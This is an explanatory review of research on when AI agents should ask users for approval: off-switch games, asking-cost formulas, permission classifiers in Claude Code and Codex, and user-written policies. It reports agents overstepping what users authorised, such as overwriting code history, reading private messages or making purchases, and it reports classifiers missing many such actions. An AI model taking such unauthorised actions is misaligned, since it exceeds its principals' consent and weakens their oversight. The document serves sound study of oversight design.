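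Inserting known targets has drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research in which bursts of frequent targets also led to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve breast screening sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Becker and colleagues found that the benefit was greatest for targets like the ones they had inserted, with little sign that it carried over to others.

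An agent that asks for confirmation could occasionally propose a goal it knows is wrong, and not act on it if the user accepts. The agent could then estimate how often users catch wrong goals from the share of these they reject, which it cannot do from approvals alone. But the deliberate errors would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. For example, a user who learns to watch for beans in the sink may still accept a goal that leaves the cupboard open.

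Planting wrong proposals would also give the user more to judge. In the STARS grocery task, one of the 16 proposals was wrong. To raise the share of wrong proposals to 25%, as in Becker and colleagues' experiment, the agent would have to plant four more, bringing the total to 20.

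## When a candidate should go to the user

Asking the user to judge a candidate is worthwhile only if the answer prevents enough harm to justify the interruption. That is often doubtful for permission requests, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An agent therefore needs a way to decide which candidates the user should judge.

### The off-switch game

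*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a simple version of this decision. A robot can carry out an action at once, announce it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what the action is worth to them.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6. If the human makes mistakes at rate *e*, waiting is worth

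0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e* = 0.6 − *e*

Asking therefore beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong. The more confident the robot is, the more accurate the human must be for asking to help. If the action had a 95% chance of being good, asking would help only if the human were wrong less than 5% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human's decision is never worse than acting or switching off, however confident the robot is, because such a human says no only when the action would have been bad. They also describe a case where asking is a mistake. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

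They model people between these extremes with the same kind of formula as Jeon and colleagues, in which mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. With β at 1, the human allows an action worth −1 in 27% of cases but an action worth −5 in less than 1%. This may be realistic for someone who considers each request, but it fits Anthropic's study badly, because someone who approves a request without reading it cannot respond to what is at stake. If the user approves everything, asking only delays the action.

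*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. Without that assumption, even a robot helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best not to defer, because the human may have less information. A user is in a similar position when an approval prompt leaves out a file's contents.

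### A rule for asking

The game does not charge anything for a question. With a cost included, an agent should ask when

*r* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *r* is the chance that a vetted candidate is wrong, *d* is the share of such errors that the user catches, *L* is the loss from an uncaught error and *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose one vetted candidate in 100 is wrong, an uncaught error costs $500, and a question takes 20 seconds of the user's time, worth 33 cents. If the user catches 14% of errors, each question prevents an average loss of 70 cents, so it is worth asking. At a catch rate of 5%, it prevents a loss of only 25 cents, which is less than the user's time is worth. The break-even catch rate is just under 7%.

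Users also reject good candidates. If they do so at rate *f*, and each wrong rejection costs *G*, the condition becomes

*r* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *r*) × *f* × *G*

In Hossain and colleagues' study of approval displays, participants who saw only a short description rejected 8.3% of the legitimate actions. If a wrong rejection costs five minutes, this adds 41 cents to the cost of each question, bringing the total to 74 cents, which is more than the user saves even at a catch rate of 14%. Half of the actions in that study were unsafe, which may have made people unusually suspicious. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests, so their wrong rejections would add at most 15 cents, and asking would still save more than it costs at a catch rate of 14%.

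The formula also shows the benefit of choosing questions carefully. If the agent can identify a group of candidates in which one in ten is wrong, asking about one of them saves $2.50 on average, even at a catch rate of 5%. KnowNo, by contrast, asks whenever its prediction set contains more than one option, regardless of what a wrong choice would cost.

### Errors that the user and the checker both miss

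Because *r* counts only errors that survive vetting, *d* must be the user's catch rate for those same errors, which may be lower than their overall catch rate. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so the comparison can show how much their decisions overlap.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
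| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If people's mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16. They refused six, or about 5%. At that rate, asking the user in the $500 example would cost more than it saves. Together, the two checks would have missed 110 commands, while multiplying their miss rates predicts 100. Adding the person raises the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

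Six is a small count, so the 95% confidence interval for this catch rate is wide, from about 2% to 11%. Asking the user would be worthwhile if the true rate were in the upper part of that range. The testers also saw unvetted requests. If the classifier had removed most of the dangerous ones first, people might have looked more carefully at the few that remained, or trusted the classifier and looked less carefully.

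### Asking about preferences and asking about danger

The testers had to spot a hidden danger. An agent can also ask because it needs to know what the user wants, which is information no checker has.

The STARS agent should ask the user about the mug in the dish rack. About 31% of its proposals in the kitchen were wrong, and a user who knows where the mugs go should catch nearly all of them. Even if a misplaced mug wastes only a minute, worth $1, asking saves about 31 cents on average, while answering takes about three seconds, worth 5 cents. For a shell command, the possible loss is much larger, but an automated checker may be better than the user at working out what the command will do.

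Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that agents need the user's judgement because instructions are imprecise and only the user has some of the missing information. In April 2026, they found that 15 of 21 production agent systems asked for approval at runtime and 14 let users write policies. None of the 21 automatically checked actions against the user's original request as a security measure. Claude Code now does something close to this by default, so their finding is no longer evidence that companies avoid the approach.

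The mistakes of Claude Code's classifier nevertheless support part of their argument. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

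Telling the checker what the user has authorised can prevent many of these mistakes. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports tests of three products' checkers on recorded actions, with and without this information.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions tested | Missed without the statement | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% |
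| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% |

The statement also reduced the share of authorised actions that the checkers wrongly blocked, to 2% or 3%. Stronger models from the same companies did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code, and more information about the files and systems involved did not reduce them overall. The checkers mainly lacked information about what the user had permitted, which an agent could get by asking the user once.

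A yes-or-no answer works best when the agent already has a complete candidate. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes asking for permission from asking for missing information. When models working with simulated tools stopped to ask something, they always got the reply, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models then acted in 117 of 120 cases where they had asked only for permission, but in only a third of cases where they had asked about timing.

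### Plans and irreversible actions

An agent can ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each action. If a task would otherwise produce 30 permission requests of 20 seconds each, a two-minute review of the plan saves eight minutes. Anthropic planted dangerous commands only in permission requests, so its study did not measure how often people catch dangers in plans. Automated checkers need a statement of what the user has authorised, and an approved plan could serve as one. Reviewing a plan cannot reveal a danger that arises only when the agent carries out a step, so later steps still need checking.

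Another option, which *Magentic-UI* uses, is to ask only about actions the user could not undo, since these have the largest *L*. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) tests a similar rule by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs containing 12,076 proposed actions. The rule would have paused all 29 actions the researchers had linked to attacks. It would also have paused harmless runs 1,904 times, and answering those questions would take a user more than ten hours at 20 seconds each.

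Pausing an action doesn't mean the user will reject it. If users caught these attacks at the rate in Anthropic's study, they would stop about four of the 29. The 29 came from a selected subset of the 949 runs that contained an attack, so the perfect result may not hold for the others.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on how the undo works. In one test in the same paper, the agent changed a document and the user then edited another paragraph. Restoring the whole document to its earlier state erased the user's edit in all four trials. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's change every time.

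*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, suggests that they want confirmation mainly when an action is irreversible or visible to others, so stakes alone may not determine when people want to be asked. The study could not separate the two factors. In Pochampally's tests, all ten models were less willing to act without asking when an action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points, but making it visible to others had almost no effect on most of them. The models may therefore fail to ask about a public post that a user would want to see first, though each result comes from only three types of scenario.

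### Automated review that returns to the user

Claude Code's auto mode gives most decisions to software and keeps the user as a last resort:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do those covered by a narrow permission rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later with version control.
3. A classifier checks everything else. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower check then reasons about the flagged actions.
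4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually.

The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. Adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of bad actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 cases of overreach.

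If a classifier mistakenly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, it would block three harmless actions in a row only about once in 16 million times. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because an agent may respond to a mistaken block by trying something similar. Even so, three blocks in a row are a much better reason to interrupt the user than a single routine command. The weakness of this trigger is that actions the classifier wrongly allows don't count towards the three.

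Codex has a similar system. OpenAI reports that the agent finds an acceptable solution after a denial in more than half of cases, and that repeated denials stop the run. The user can override a denial, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this approves only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry again. A mistaken override therefore has a much smaller effect than a mistaken yes in STARS, where the agent stores the yes permanently.

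Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The possible loss from such changes is large enough to justify careful reading, and the 13.6% catch rate may not apply to a careful reader.

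### Permission rules that users write in advance

Users could also decide beforehand which actions the agent must ask about. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which reports the 113-person experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite. The participants did not work in software, and the agent they supervised proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

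One group had to approve every action. For another, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user. People in the last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | User approves every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
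|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching requests that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead did so automatically under an "allow" rule. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions without further effort from the user.

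The difference in approvals is partly because people who had chosen "never" did not see those requests, but that cannot explain why the group that wrote rules blocked less overall. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this. Yan also added some participants only to the group that wrote rules, so the assignment was not fully random. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from approving every action remained statistically reliable.

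The results also suggest that asking users fewer questions doesn't necessarily make them more careful. When the model reviewed requests first, seven of the ten that reached users were overreach, compared with seven of 18 when users had to review every request, yet users did not catch more of it. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause fatigue.

People in all three groups caught far more than the testers in Anthropic's study did. They judged plain descriptions of the agent's proposed actions and mainly had to decide whether they had asked for them. They may have welcomed some of the actions that counted as overreach. For example, 88% of those asked to approve each action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

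### Agents that learn when to ask

An agent could judge each case itself instead of following fixed rules, but a model may judge that it should ask and still not do so. Pochampally had ten models judge proposed actions, then gave them the same scenarios as tasks to carry out. All ten chose to ask less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask the user in only 4.2% of tasks. When three of the models received explicit rules about when to ask, they followed them in at least 97% of cases, averaged over cases that called for acting and for asking. The problem therefore seems to be unclear instructions, although the cases with written rules were simpler than much real work.

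Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small separate model to decide whether an agent should carry out an action, ask the user or refuse. It learned from 7,767 labelled actions, most of them on real office software that the researchers ran themselves. Unless refusal is the most likely answer, it calculates

*q* = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and lets the action go ahead if *q* reaches a chosen threshold. The best-balanced threshold was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Like the rule for asking, this demands more certainty where a mistake would cost more.

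| | Safety Sentry | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 91.0% | 72.7% |
| Asked when it should have acted | 5.1% | 13.5% |
| Acted when it should have asked | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Correct decisions on an unfamiliar email service | 85.4% | 80.8% |

Safety Sentry could also adapt to a description of the user. In cases where the user's cautiousness or permissiveness should change the decision, its accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, but only Safety Sentry had trained on labels of this kind. On the unfamiliar email service, Safety Sentry asked the user in 16.5% of cases where it should have acted. Language models wrote the labels and the researchers settled disagreements, so the scores measure agreement with the researchers' view of when to ask, not whether a user's answer would have prevented an error.

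*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the human overseer's choices as well as the agent's. At every step, the agent either acts or asks, and the overseer either trusts it or checks. The overseer can change or stop an action only if the agent asks and the overseer checks. Both receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and checking.

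In a grid world with lava, the penalty is 50 points for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and checking. The overseer always replaces an unsafe step with a safe one, so for a single step, asking is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%. If the overseer caught only 13.6% of unsafe steps, the threshold would rise to about 3%. After training, the agent and overseer avoided the lava entirely and intervened at about 28% of steps.

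Overman and Bayati then trained two language models together, one as the agent and the other in the role of the human overseer. They trained on 114 simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and were tested on 30 others. The agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones, while the overseer model checked at nearly every risky point. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to ask selectively when its overseer is reliable, but not what it would learn from someone who approves without reading.

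When one person oversees several agents, each question can also delay the answer to another. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search for missing information, ask the person or continue with other work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. That chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so at some point asking becomes the better choice. An agent with other work can be better off asking earlier, because it can keep working while it waits.

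Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each agent separately always puts the right question first. Their method estimates how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced the total penalty for delays, searches and questions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. If answers become less reliable as questions accumulate, as Anthropic's study suggests, the agents should probably ask less than they would under this method.
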